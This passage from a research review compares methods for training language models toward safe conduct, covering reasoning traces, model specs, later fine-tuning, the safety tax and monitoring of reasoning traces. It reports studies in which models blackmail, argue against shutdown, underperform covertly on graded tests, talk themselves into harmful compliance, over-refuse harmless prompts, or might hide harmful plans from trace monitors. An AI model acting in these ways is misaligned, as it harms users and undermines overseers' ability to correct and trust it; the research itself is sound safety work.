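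If full RL generalised best, beating even training on fresh samples of the model's own approved answers, the objective itself would matter. If those two methods did equally well and beat the others, the advantage would come from learning on-policy. If moving from narrow to varied prompts changed the results more than any choice of method, developers should focus on the data. The researchers would also need to change the models' beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, because RL might do best on the ordinary tests by teaching the model to please whoever scores them.

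Present evidence favours the last two outcomes over the first. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on fresh samples of the model's own correct answers was enough to match RL, and in the safety studies, changing the examples or the reward usually made more difference than changing the training method. But the direct evidence on sampling concerns forgetting in a small model. The full experiment would take 80 training runs, which would need far less compute with small models. However, Ren and colleagues found that weak models copy the surface features of their examples, while stronger ones learn the method behind them. Using small models could therefore make SFT look worse than it would be in the models that companies release.

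## Which part of the reasoning makes behaviour transfer

If the choice of examples usually matters more than the choice between SFT and RL, it would help to know what makes some examples much better than others. Several of the best results came from examples that include reasons, but adding reasons changes several things at once. The text contains a rule or value that also applies in other situations. A model trained on it may start to think before it answers. The text is also longer and mentions subjects such as blackmail and oversight more often, which may make the model more alert to them.

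Any of these could produce the improvement. Researchers can tell them apart by changing one thing and seeing what happens to the gain:

| Change | If the content of the reasons matters | If thinking before answering matters | If more text is enough | If the topic is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasons with unrelated filler | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
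| Put the reasons after the answer | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Switch off thinking in the test | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Keep the topic but argue for the opposite conduct | Behaviour gets worse | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |

These are predictions for each explanation on its own. If several are partly right, a change will remove only some of the gain.

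### Boxed answers

The simplest experiment doesn't involve safety. De la Fuente and Conmy wanted a small model, Qwen3-4B, to put all its final answers in a box, as is common in mathematics. They trained it on 150 arithmetic and algebra problems with boxed answers, then asked it about other topics, such as gifts, facts and technical problems. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers, so it had mostly learnt to box answers to maths problems. They then added one sentence to the start of every training answer, in which the model states that it always puts its final answer in a box. They also tried sentences that don't mention boxes.

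| Start of each training answer | Non-maths answers in a box |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 10.3% |
| The boxing rule | 94.5% |
| The boxing rule, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other filler sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The 97.4% result is good evidence that content matters. In that run, training ignored the boxed answer, so the model had no direct practice in writing one. It learnt to state the rule and then followed it. The rule doesn't have to come first. When the researchers put paraphrases of it anywhere from the first to the fifth sentence, a similar model boxed 95.6% of its non-maths answers.

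De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why the filler helped. The filler sentences were all about as long as the rule, but the best produced 62% of the rule's gain and the worst only 13%. They suspect that the phrase "set of problems" makes the model treat a question about gifts as an exercise with a formatted answer.

Another possibility is that the filler became a cue. Every training answer that began with the sentence ended in a box, so the model may have learnt to open all its answers with the sentence and to expect a box after it. If $s$ is the opening sentence, the boxing rate is

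$$P(\text{box}) = P(s)\,P(\text{box} \mid s) + (1-P(s))\,P(\text{box} \mid \text{no } s)$$

Suppose that the model opens 80% of its non-maths answers with the filler, boxes 75% of those, and boxes 10% of the rest. It would then box 62% of its non-maths answers overall. Researchers could check this by counting how often the model writes the filler, and by starting answers with the filler themselves. When De la Fuente and Conmy started answers with the rule, boxing became more likely. Researchers could also train the model on the filler with no loss on the boxed answer. If the filler is only a cue, the model should then box few answers, because it would not have learned to connect the filler with boxing.

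Even the sentence that worked only states what the model always does, without explaining why anyone would want that. The experiment therefore shows the value of stating a general rule, which is a weaker claim than Anthropic's view that a model should learn why an action is right.

### Animal welfare and self-preservation

Two further experiments use real explanations. In one, GPT-4.1 answered everyday questions involving animals, such as whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside. It then rewrote each answer to bring out the moral reasons, and wrote a third version that gave the same advice for practical reasons instead. All three versions recommend moving the spider, the second because spiders may have experiences that matter morally and the third because moving it avoids a mess.

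After training on 2,500 answers of one kind, each model answered 200 new prompts, and a judge scored the concern for animals expressed in its answers from 0 to 5. The models trained on moral reasons scored higher than the one trained on practical reasons. This is consistent with the idea that content matters, but the test made the result almost inevitable, because the judge scored expressions of concern, which the researchers had removed from the practical answers. A fairer test would score only the recommendation, in situations where kindness to the animal is the less practical choice.

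In the other experiment, researchers trained a model to argue against being shut down. The training answers cited losses such as accumulated context and unfinished work. In a comparison set, the researchers removed the model's personal stake, so that "I do want to keep answering questions" became a statement that continued operation is useful. They then tested the models in 36 conversations about shutdown or replacement, each up to eight turns long. The model whose training answers gave the most explicit personal reasons showed the strongest self-preservation. For example, when acting as a university's help-desk assistant, it kept recommending itself to a user who had asked only for a short incident note.

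Both sets of training answers discussed shutdown, so the topic alone can't explain the difference. But the comparison answers also recommended keeping the system running and gave reasons. The experiment therefore compares stronger reasons with weaker ones and doesn't show what would happen without any. It does show that explanations can strengthen bad behaviour as well as good.

### Better reasoning or just more of it

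If more text were enough, long reasoning traces should work better than short ones. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared several kinds of trace, all followed by safe answers to harmful requests. Some were long traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote without special instructions. Others came from DeepSeek-R1 under a prompt that told it to identify risks and refuse without wavering. GPT-4o wrote short traces, and also traces that follow a template and check the request against eight categories of harm. The last set had empty traces and a fixed refusal. These are the average success rates of three kinds of attack after training:

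| Traces in the training examples | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Long, no special instructions | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| Long, instructed not to waver | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Template | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Empty, fixed refusal | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

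Short traces did about as well as good long ones and much better than ordinary long ones, so length didn't explain the benefit. The researchers attributed much of the difference to what they call weak vacillation, where the model rejects the harmful request but hesitates over an innocent-looking part of the jailbreak, such as playing a character. A safety classifier let these traces through because they contain nothing harmful. When the researchers removed them from a small training set, along with traces that had other faults, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 21%. Removing only the traces with other faults hadn't helped.

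The empty traces worked much worse in three of the four models. Qwen3-14B was the exception, perhaps because it came with a mode that skips thinking and so could already answer after an empty trace. But its score on a coding test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. Each attack used only 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Training on good explanations can also make a model worse at the task they explain. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) describes training a model to detect harm that arises from the combination of a picture and its caption. The model scored 88.4 out of 100 after training on verdicts alone and 78.4 after training on explanations and verdicts. Shown a printer with the phrase "look like a million bucks", the model trained on explanations described both correctly but took them to be about financial empowerment. It missed the suggestion of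 counterfeiting and so reached the wrong verdict.

The order of the explanation and the answer can matter too. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), models predicted from medical records whether a patient would develop dementia within five years. Across 504 configurations, training on an explanation followed by the prediction consistently gave worse results than training on the prediction alone. Moving the same explanation after the prediction restored performance. Experts had found the explanations medically accurate, but the model that wrote them had been given the outcome. The trained model had to write its explanation before predicting the outcome, which is much harder.

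Neither study tested unfamiliar settings, so they don't contradict the results on transfer. They do suggest that reasons will help most when the right decision follows from them and the model can produce them without already knowing the answer. A model can work out what to do about Kyle's affair from the rule "never threaten people", once it has noticed the threat. But an accurate account of one patient's risk factors isn't enough for it to work out which of them matter in the next patient.

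### Switching off the thinking

A model trained on reasons usually also thinks before it acts in the test, so most experiments can't separate what it learnt from what it works out on the spot. In SIGMA, Zhang and colleagues switched off thinking after training. These are the average rates of blackmail, leaking and lethal action:

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Before SIGMA | 79.1% | 84.0% |
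| After SFT with traces | 3.8% | 38.4% |
| After RL | 9.0% | 32.5% |

SFT lowered the rate by 75 points with thinking on and by 46 points, about 60% as much, with thinking off. If the model had learnt only to deliberate well, the gain should have disappeared with thinking off, and if deliberation made no difference, the rate should have stayed near 3.8%. The RL model kept about 73% of its gain. Its training graded only the final answers, which may explain why it depended less on its reasoning traces.

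These percentages are only a rough division between the two explanations. The models had trained with thinking on, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliarity of working with it off, in which case the figures would exaggerate the role of thinking. A model without a private trace may also reason in its visible reply, in which case the figures would understate that role.

Thinking didn't improve every result. On AgentHarm, switching it off lowered the SFT model's harm score from 14.8 to 9.5, but also lowered its score on harmless tasks from 76.7 to 66.4. Without thinking, the model seems to have become less willing or less able to carry out tasks in general.

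The reasoning traces suggest that a model doesn't need to recite its principles to follow them. In one test scenario, a model organising a climate conference is asked for subtle ways to handle sceptics. The SFT model quoted clauses of the spec, even though the spec wasn't in the prompt. The RL model made the same decision to respect human oversight without mentioning the spec. This is only one example, but it fits the RL model's smaller loss when thinking was off.

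### Rules, explanations and titles

If content matters, the content of the model spec should matter too. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One had only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third broke each rule into many subrules. They made the explained version and the subrule version equally long, and trained models on the same amount of text about each spec, so length can't explain any difference between those two.

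Both additions lowered misalignment compared with rules alone. The explanations did more to prevent policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

This makes sense if an explanation limits how a model can interpret a rule. A rule against harming the company's interests could seem to support blackmail if the model thinks its replacement will be bad for the company. An explanation that the rule exists to keep people in control makes that interpretation much harder to justify. A subrule could also prevent the misreading, but only if its author had foreseen it.

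Zhang and colleagues tested similar specs in SIGMA, adding a chapter on helpfulness to each. The version with explanations and the version with subrules performed about equally well. A spec reduced to the titles of its principles improved alignment less. A capable model can infer a good deal from a title such as "Act within sanctioned limits", but apparently not everything in the detailed text.

The two studies agree that detail helps, but differ on whether explanations are better than subrules. They measured different things, which may account for much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues found the clearest advantage of explanations in how models reasoned about their policies, whereas SIGMA compared what models did. SIGMA also used a newer model, which may be able to work out the purpose of a rule without being told. And SIGMA could easily have missed a modest advantage for explanations,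 since its misalignment rate moved by several points when only the amount of data changed.

The subject of the spec made a larger difference. A SIGMA spec containing only the safety chapters reduced misalignment the most, but the model's score on harmless AgentHarm tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. A spec containing only the helpfulness chapter did little to reduce harmful compliance or power-seeking, even though it was long and full of explanations.

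### The topic and the lesson

The study of 120-billion-parameter models led by Desiree Cho seems to count against training on reasoning. Adding a passage of explicit deliberation to the constitutional documents almost doubled their length but made no lasting difference, and neither did the order in which the constitution's values were presented to the models. According to the University of Oxford, the presence of constitutional content mattered more than its structure.

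More text alone doesn't explain this result well. But the result doesn't show that reasons are useless. Anthropic's constitution already gives reasons for the values it describes, so models could still learn those reasons from documents without a separate deliberation passage. The comparison models weren't trained on any documents about AI ethics, so the benefit could also have come from the topic.

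Documents that teach the opposite lesson are a better test of the topic explanation. In OpenAI's experiment, documents about good conduct and documents about bad conduct had much the same effect on most chat tests, as that explanation predicts. But they moved multiple-choice answers in opposite directions, and the documents about good conduct did more to prevent blackmail, which the topic alone can't explain. Being alert to a topic may help a model notice that a request is suspicious, but how it responds seems to depend more on the lesson it learnt.

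The cheese experiment also supports this. Its two models were trained on the same conversations but learnt different values. Extra text or extra attention to cheese would have affected both models in the same way, so neither explains the difference.

### Inside the models

If reasoning traces only taught a model to write a longer introduction, we might expect the part of the model that produces refusals to stay much the same. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem looked for that part in three small open models. They trained one version of each model on harmful and harmless requests with plain answers, and another with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They trained a third version without reasoning, using ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

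They first measured each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. In all three models, plain SFT and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In two of the models, after training with reasoning, the difference between harmful and harmless requests grew gradually through the layers, whereas after plain SFT it peaked in the middle layers.

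Then they replaced parts of a model's activity on a harmful request with the corresponding activity on a harmless one, to see which parts affected refusal. In Llama, the most influential part after plain SFT was an attention head, a component that moves information between words. After training with reasoning, it was an MLP layer, which processes the information at each word. Gemma also relied mainly on MLP layers after training with reasoning, but Qwen did so after every kind of training. The three models therefore don't share a single "reasoning circuit", although training with reasoning changed all of them.

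This is evidence that the traces affect more than wording. But any long introduction would probably cause some change, because a model that starts with a trace doesn't have to choose immediately between refusing and complying. The study didn't test filler in place of reasoning, so its results don't show whether the content of the traces caused the change.

A different way of computing refusals also wasn't always a better one. These are the success rates of attacks on two collections of jailbreaks:

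| Model | Collection | Plain SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | StrongREJECT | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | WildJailbreak | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | StrongREJECT | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

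Training with reasoning helped a great deal on StrongREJECT but little or not at all on WildJailbreak. ORPO did better on both without any reasoning, though its training set had a different mix of requests. Mistakes in a reasoning trace can also carry over into the answer. In one failure, the Llama model trained with reasoning concluded in its trace that a request for misinformation was safe, and then complied.

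### The same action for different reasons

The two explanations that have held up best are that the content of the reasons affects what a model does in new settings, and that thinking when it answers helps the model apply what it has learnt. More text can produce some transfer in the boxing experiment, but that doesn't explain why short traces work better than long ones. The topic may account for some improvements in chat, but it doesn't explain why models learn different lessons from documents on the same subject.

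It is still unclear whether a model needs the reason for a rule or only a clear statement of it. Researchers could test this with a set of office dilemmas in which an AI declines to use private information against someone, writing four versions of each response. The first would give no reason, and the second would add a neutral summary of the emails. The third would state the rule that the AI never threatens people, and the fourth would explain that a threat takes away a person's free choice. The researchers should keep the rest of each response word for word the same, because a model that rewrites the whole response may pass on other tendencies. The summary, the rule and the explanation should be equally long and mention the private information equally often.

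The test should then include cases that the rule doesn't literally cover. For instance, the AI could try to prevent its replacement without making a threat, by quietly changing an employee's medical appointment so that he misses the meeting about it. A model that had learnt only the rule might do this, while one that had learnt the explanation should avoid it, because it also takes away the employee's choice. If both behaved equally well, stating the rule would be enough, at least for cases this close to it. If the neutral summary worked as well as either, the content of the reasons would matter much less than the present evidence suggests.

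Running each model with thinking on and off would show how much its behaviour depends on reasoning before it responds. It would be best to train separate versions with and without reasoning traces, so that both settings are familiar from training. The judge should score only what the model does, since a model trained on explanations will sound more principled.

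## Whether the gains survive later training, and what they cost

Developers usually continue training a model after safety training, to improve its coding, mathematics and other skills, and customers may fine-tune it again for their own purposes. This later training can make the model less safe, so a low misalignment rate measured straight after safety training may not last. Safety training can also make a model worse at other tasks.

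### Later reinforcement learning

Anthropic tested whether its gains would last, using a model of its small Haiku class. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions:

1. SFT on ordinary chat and agent data, mostly harmless uses such as mathematics and coding.
2. Training on documents about the constitution, then the same SFT.
3. The documents, then high-quality SFT on avoiding harm.
4. The documents, then high-quality SFT on questions about the model's own values and beliefs.

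The researchers then trained each version with RL on harmlessness and tested it along the way. The benefits of the documents and the better SFT lasted through RL, and the researchers report that adding them to RL gave a better final model.

This was an easy test, because the RL rewarded the same kind of conduct as the earlier training. RL on coding tasks that a model can pass by cheating would be a much harder test. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which misbehaved in none of its runs on the agentic misalignment evaluation. This is some evidence that the gains survive the extensive training a production model gets for other abilities, but Anthropic improved its data, environments and rewards at the same time, which may also explain the result.

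The effects of OpenAI's documents about good and bad conduct tended to disappear during RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, which was a harder test. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during RL, whichever documents the model had read. The effect lasted better in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the later training was SFT and preference training. The model with good-conduct documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without extra documents. But those figures come from multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI also still saw a difference on that kind of test.

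Baines and colleagues found that the gain from training on documents about a charter depends on the type of training that follows. They trained a Gemma model on tasks from their shipping game in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. With SFT, the documents made the model follow the charter about 34 percentage points more often. With RL and no thinking, the gain was about 8 points, and the model usually chose the cheapest crew. Finding the lowest price is easier than applying the charter, which may be why the model learned to do that under RL when both earned the same reward. With thinking on, the documents helped more, and RL reduced their effect slightly. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning trace but then chose the cheapest crew.

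The effects of deliberative alignment can also weaken slightly with later training. After anti-scheming training had cut covert actions by o4-mini about thirtyfold, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model further to improve its capabilities. In one test of deliberate underperformance, the number of covert runs then rose from none in 600 to 14 in 600, and the model didn't mention the anti-scheming spec in any of the 14. In many of them, it reasoned about how its answers would be graded and wrongly concluded that the developers wanted a low score. The extra training may therefore have made the model less likely to consult the spec without introducing any new intent to deceive. The researchers left this analysis out of their paper because they hadn't had time to check it properly.

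Jagadeesh and colleagues call the gains from their RL on good conduct persistent, meaning that the gains hold up under adversarial pressure, not that they survive further training.

### Later fine-tuning on harmless data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can undo safety training even when the new examples have nothing to do with safety. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B released by Li and colleagues and trained them further on generic instructions, with answers and reasoning traces generated by Qwen. One version had learnt good conduct from SFT alone, and the other had trained on documents about the spec before SFT.

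Both models got better at graduate-level science questions but behaved worse. At its worst point, the SFT-only model had lost 88% of its improvement on the agentic misalignment evaluation, and the model with documents had lost 39%. For example, if safety training had cut a misalignment rate from 40% to 10%, losing 88% of that improvement would raise the rate to about 36%, while losing 39% would raise it to about 22%. Each model had only one training run, but the gap is large.

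Training on Qwen's answers may have pulled the model back towards Qwen's old character as well as its old way of reasoning. Qwen misbehaved in over 40% of runs before its safety training, and several studies have found that a model can pass on its tendencies to models trained on its answers, even when those answers are harmless. Harmless answers from a better-behaved model might do less damage, though the model being trained could lose some of its ability.

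How much of the good behaviour survives also depends on how the later developer trains the model. LoRA, a common shortcut, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the good behaviour eroded more when they continued training the added weights that held the safety training than when they merged those weights into the model and trained a fresh set, or trained the whole model.

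### Reasoning in another model's style

Li and colleagues didn't test whether their training damaged the model's other abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3-32B answered 70% correctly before safety training, while the released SFT-only version answered 46% correctly. The version with documents did better, at 57%, and also misbehaved less overall.

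Part of the loss came from questions the model never finished answering. In a similar run that trained all of the model's weights, the model gave a final answer to only about 71% of questions, compared with 98% before training. A longer limit would probably not have helped, since almost all of its final answers came well before the limit. It also did worse than the original model on the questions it finished, so its reasoning had got worse too.

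The likely cause is that the training traces came from Claude Opus. A model that has learnt to solve problems with its own phrases, steps and checks may reason badly when it has to imitate another model's reasoning. The SFT loss is highest on the words the model would not have chosen itself. If it gives 95 words of a 100-word trace a probability of 0.9 each and the other five a probability of 0.01 each, those five words account for about 70% of the loss.

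De la Fuente and Conmy tested this explanation on their small models for animal welfare and self-preservation. They had either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrite the same GPT-4.1 answers to bring out the reasons. The students trained on their own rewrites kept more of their GPQA score. Using a stronger teacher didn't prevent the drop. Students that began at 73% to 74% fell to 57% to 60% with rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, but only to 67% to 69% with rewrites by a larger Qwen model. So closeness to the student's own style seems to matter more than the teacher's ability. The damage varies by test, with no clear difference on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

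Having the student write everything isn't a complete answer, because its own rewrites taught both traits less strongly. A better solution was to keep the stronger model's examples and add ordinary instructions answered by the student, a method known as replay. For Qwen3-32B, the results were as follows:

| Training | GPQA | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 70% | 40% to 46% |
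| Claude's examples of good conduct | 48% | 2% to 3% |
| Qwen's own examples of good conduct | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's examples, ignoring the 5% of tokens that most surprised Qwen | 63% | 4% |
| Claude's examples, then ordinary answers by Qwen | 71% | 41% |
| Claude's examples mixed with ordinary answers by Qwen | 69% | 4% |

The researchers measured some of these figures at different times, so differences of a few points mean little. But the last two rows differ greatly in misalignment. Training on the ordinary answers afterwards restored the model's ability but erased its good conduct, while mixing them in from the start preserved both. This makes sense if mixed training has to preserve good conduct and the model's own way of reasoning throughout, whereas nothing in a separate later stage protects the good conduct.

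The mixture had 9,963 examples by Claude and 2,956 by Qwen, so replay made up less than a quarter of it. When Claude Sonnet answered the same ordinary instructions instead, the GPQA score was only 39%, compared with 72% in the matching run with Qwen's answers, so adding general data was not enough by itself. The researchers didn't test reasoning on questions related to the trained behaviour, where the model might still reason badly in Claude's style.

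### The safety tax

Researchers call the loss of reasoning ability from safety training the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it by comparing the model's reasoning performance $\mathcal{J}_r$ before and after, where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before safety training and $\theta$ for the weights after it:

$$\text{tax} = \max\bigl(0,\ \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\bigr)$$

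The term comes from *Safety Tax* (2025), which studied models that had lost some of their safety while learning to reason. Training them on direct refusals restored their safety but lowered reasoning accuracy by about 15 points in two of the models. Training on SafeChain, a dataset with longer reasoning, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

The tax can be much higher. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, on each of three safety datasets. They suspected that the examples' unfamiliar style caused the damage, so they also had s1.1-7B rephrase every trace and answer in its own words before training. If a rewrite rambled on or commented on the instructions, they kept the original. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.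 These were the averages afterwards:

| Safety dataset | Original examples | Rewritten examples | Share of the loss repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |

Rewriting the examples made the model only slightly less safe. On three sets of harmful requests, it gave safe responses 38% of the time before training, 99.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples and 96.3% after training on the rewritten ones. Its GPQA score fell from 39.9% to 25.8% with the original examples, but only to 37.9% with the rewritten ones. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with its average reasoning score falling from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

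Xie and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in style is a primary cause of the tax. Their evidence is strongest for DirectRefusal, but that dataset's traces all follow the same short pattern and end in a refusal. Training on them may teach the model to stop thinking early, which would badly hurt its mathematics whatever style they were in. STAR-1's traces contain real deliberation, and rewriting them recovered only a fifth of the loss. Either STAR-1 was already close to the model's style, or something other than style causes much of the tax.

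Another result suggests that safety training can avoid reducing reasoning ability if it changes only a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained a model this way on rewritten examples, safety rose to 98.7% and reasoning didn't fall. They present this as a further success for rewriting, but when they used the original examples instead, the model's scores on all three sets of harmful requests were exactly the same as before training. That training seems to have had no effect, so it isn't a useful comparison.

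Reasoning scores also don't show how often a model refuses harmless requests. Before safety training, the model answered all the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. After SFT on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it answered only about half. R1-ACT also teaches the model to judge some requests harmless, and the model trained on it answered 81%. When trained on just ten harmful examples from R1-ACT, it answered 44%. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples made the model respond safely to 88% to 98% of harmful requests, and took this as evidence that it already knew what was harmful. But the model may mostly have learnt to refuse, since it answered fewer than half of the harmless prompts.

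*SAVeR²* tries to avoid the tax with RL. It first uses SFT to teach the model to reason about safety, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally trains with several rewards that a program can check.

### When reasoning training weakens safety

Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open models that other developers had trained to reason about harmless subjects such as mathematics and code. These models complied with 60% to 95% of plainly harmful requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the original models.

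The models often justified harmful requests in their reasoning before complying. In a typical trace, the model writes that the request is illegal, then that the user might be a researcher or a novelist, though the user has said nothing to suggest this, and then helps. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They found it in both SFT and RL models, and in one model whose 1,000 training examples contained none of the usual justifications. It accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so it can't be the whole explanation.

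Ren and colleagues found that training on mathematics solutions with long reasoning traces made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the same solutions without traces had a far smaller effect. Excuses such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before any of this training. Long traces have more room for such phrases, which may explain part of the difference in these percentages, but not the rise in compliance.

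They suggest that the models generalised too well. Training on long solutions to hard problems teaches a model to keep looking for a way round every obstacle, and when a request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's own tendency to refuse. If so, the same habit improves its science and coding scores and weakens its refusals.

The models still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked three of them directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the harmful requests correctly. The researchers also measured one model's internal signals for compliance and perceived harm while it was reasoning. After a sentence with an excuse, the compliance signal rose and the perceived harm signal fell. When they had the model write a sentence without an excuse at the same point, neither signal changed much. This is good evidence that the excuses help cause the compliance.

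Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, looked for the cause in the model's internal representations. They found one direction that separates refusing from complying and another that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. In two Qwen2.5 models, the two directions pointed slightly against each other, so training that improved reasoning could push the model away from refusal. They measured the push in each layer $\ell$ as

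$$d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{after}} - h_\ell^{\text{before}}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the model's internal state on a harmful request and $\hat{S}_\ell$ is the direction of refusal. A negative $d_\ell$ means a move towards compliance. Adding a penalty on $d_\ell^2$ during reasoning training restored safety and kept the reasoning scores. The explanation fits the larger model better. In the smaller one, the layers moved in both directions and nearly cancelled out, yet it too became less safe.

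Zhu and colleagues also show that the effect doesn't occur in every model. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% in the 7-billion-parameter one. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a Gemma model and a Ministral model didn't meet their criterion, which requires safety to fall while reasoning holds up. The Gemma and Ministral models could hardly have met it, because both lost reasoning ability. The size of the effect also depends on the scoring. Yong and Bach set the threshold for a harmful answer at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Ren and colleagues counted only answers rated 5.

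A small amount of safety data prevents most of the damage if developers add it during the reasoning training. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original Qwen model with 50 STAR-1 examples mixed into the 1,000 reasoning examples. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. Xie and colleagues instead trained s1.1-7B on 1,000 STAR-1 examples after its reasoning training, and its average reasoning score fell by 17 points. The two studies used different amounts of safety data and different tests, so the order of training may not be the only reason their results differ. But replay showed the same pattern, where mixing the two kinds of data preserved what the model had learned from both and training on one after the other didn't.

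### Reading the traces for bad intentions

Reasoning traces also help developers catch misbehaviour, because another model, called a monitor, can read them and raise an alarm when the agent plans something harmful. This can work well for self-jailbreaking. When Yong and Bach had GPT-5 look for excuses in 250 traces that they had labelled by hand, it found 93% of the traces with excuses, and 94% of those it flagged did contain one.

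Training on well-behaved traces might make it harder to catch misconduct by monitoring traces, because a model could learn to leave harmful plans out of them more readily than it learns to give those plans up. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does something harmful in 50 of 1,000 runs and its traces reveal the plan in 90% of them. A monitor that spots every revealed plan misses five harmful runs. If safety training cuts the harmful runs to 20 but only 20% of those traces reveal the plan, the monitor misses 16. Nobody has shown that deliberative alignment has this effect, but a falling misalignment rate would not rule it out.

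A monitor may also see traces that look bad when the answer is fine. In about 37% of the safe responses from Yong and Bach's retrained model, the trace still contained excuses, but the model refused anyway. Further training could remove those excuses, but then the monitor would lose its warning when the model does act on them.

One reply is that developers can teach good conduct without training on traces. Li and colleagues trained on documents about the spec, then on answers without traces. Kutasov and colleagues say that documents can show careful thought about principles "without directly injecting scratchpad reasoning", and their advice data contained no private reasoning. In RL, developers can base the reward on the final answer alone, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment and SIGMA. None of these methods directly rewards a model for a trace that looks innocent.

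They can still change the traces indirectly, because the same weights produce the trace and the answer. For example, the advice data made Claude's private reasoning about blackmail more principled. That is welcome if Claude now decides for those reasons, but a model that had only learnt to sound principled would write similar traces. OpenAI says that training on documents about misaligned AIs might make a model harder to monitor by making the subject more salient to it, but didn't measure this.

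Leaving the traces alone also has a drawback. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that during RL for capabilities, a model's traces accumulated unusual terms that are hard to interpret. Anti-scheming training, which starts with SFT on readable traces, made such terms less common. Some training on traces may therefore make them easier for a monitor to understand, even if it also gives the model practice in writing what a monitor would approve.

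## Whether the tests measure safe behaviour in new situations

A fall in a model's misalignment rate is reassuring only if the model would behave as well outside the test, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. Researchers have repeatedly reused the same published scenarios, and newer models often detect that they are being tested. In 2026, Claude models also attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises, although Anthropic had found no sign of anything so serious in its pre-release tests.

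### One set of scenarios, used many times

A test is contaminated if it, or text about it, appeared in the model's training data. Anthropic published the agentic misalignment scenarios in 2025, so the training data of models pretrained later may include text about Kyle and his affair. Such a model might recognise the emails and have learnt that people condemn blackmail in this scenario. It might also have learnt that AI models in this position tend to choose blackmail. Contamination could therefore lower or raise the misalignment rate.

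Kutasov and colleagues guarded against this by running most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models, all pretrained before Anthropic published the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the difficult-advice data, so the model that produced the data hadn't been pretrained on the published scenarios either. The protection is incomplete for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic trained the released version, though not the base model, on scenarios like those in the test.

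The models that Li and colleagues used were also released before the scenarios. SIGMA started from a newer Qwen model, but that model misbehaved in most runs before its safety training, so any text about the test in its earlier training data had not been enough to make it pass.

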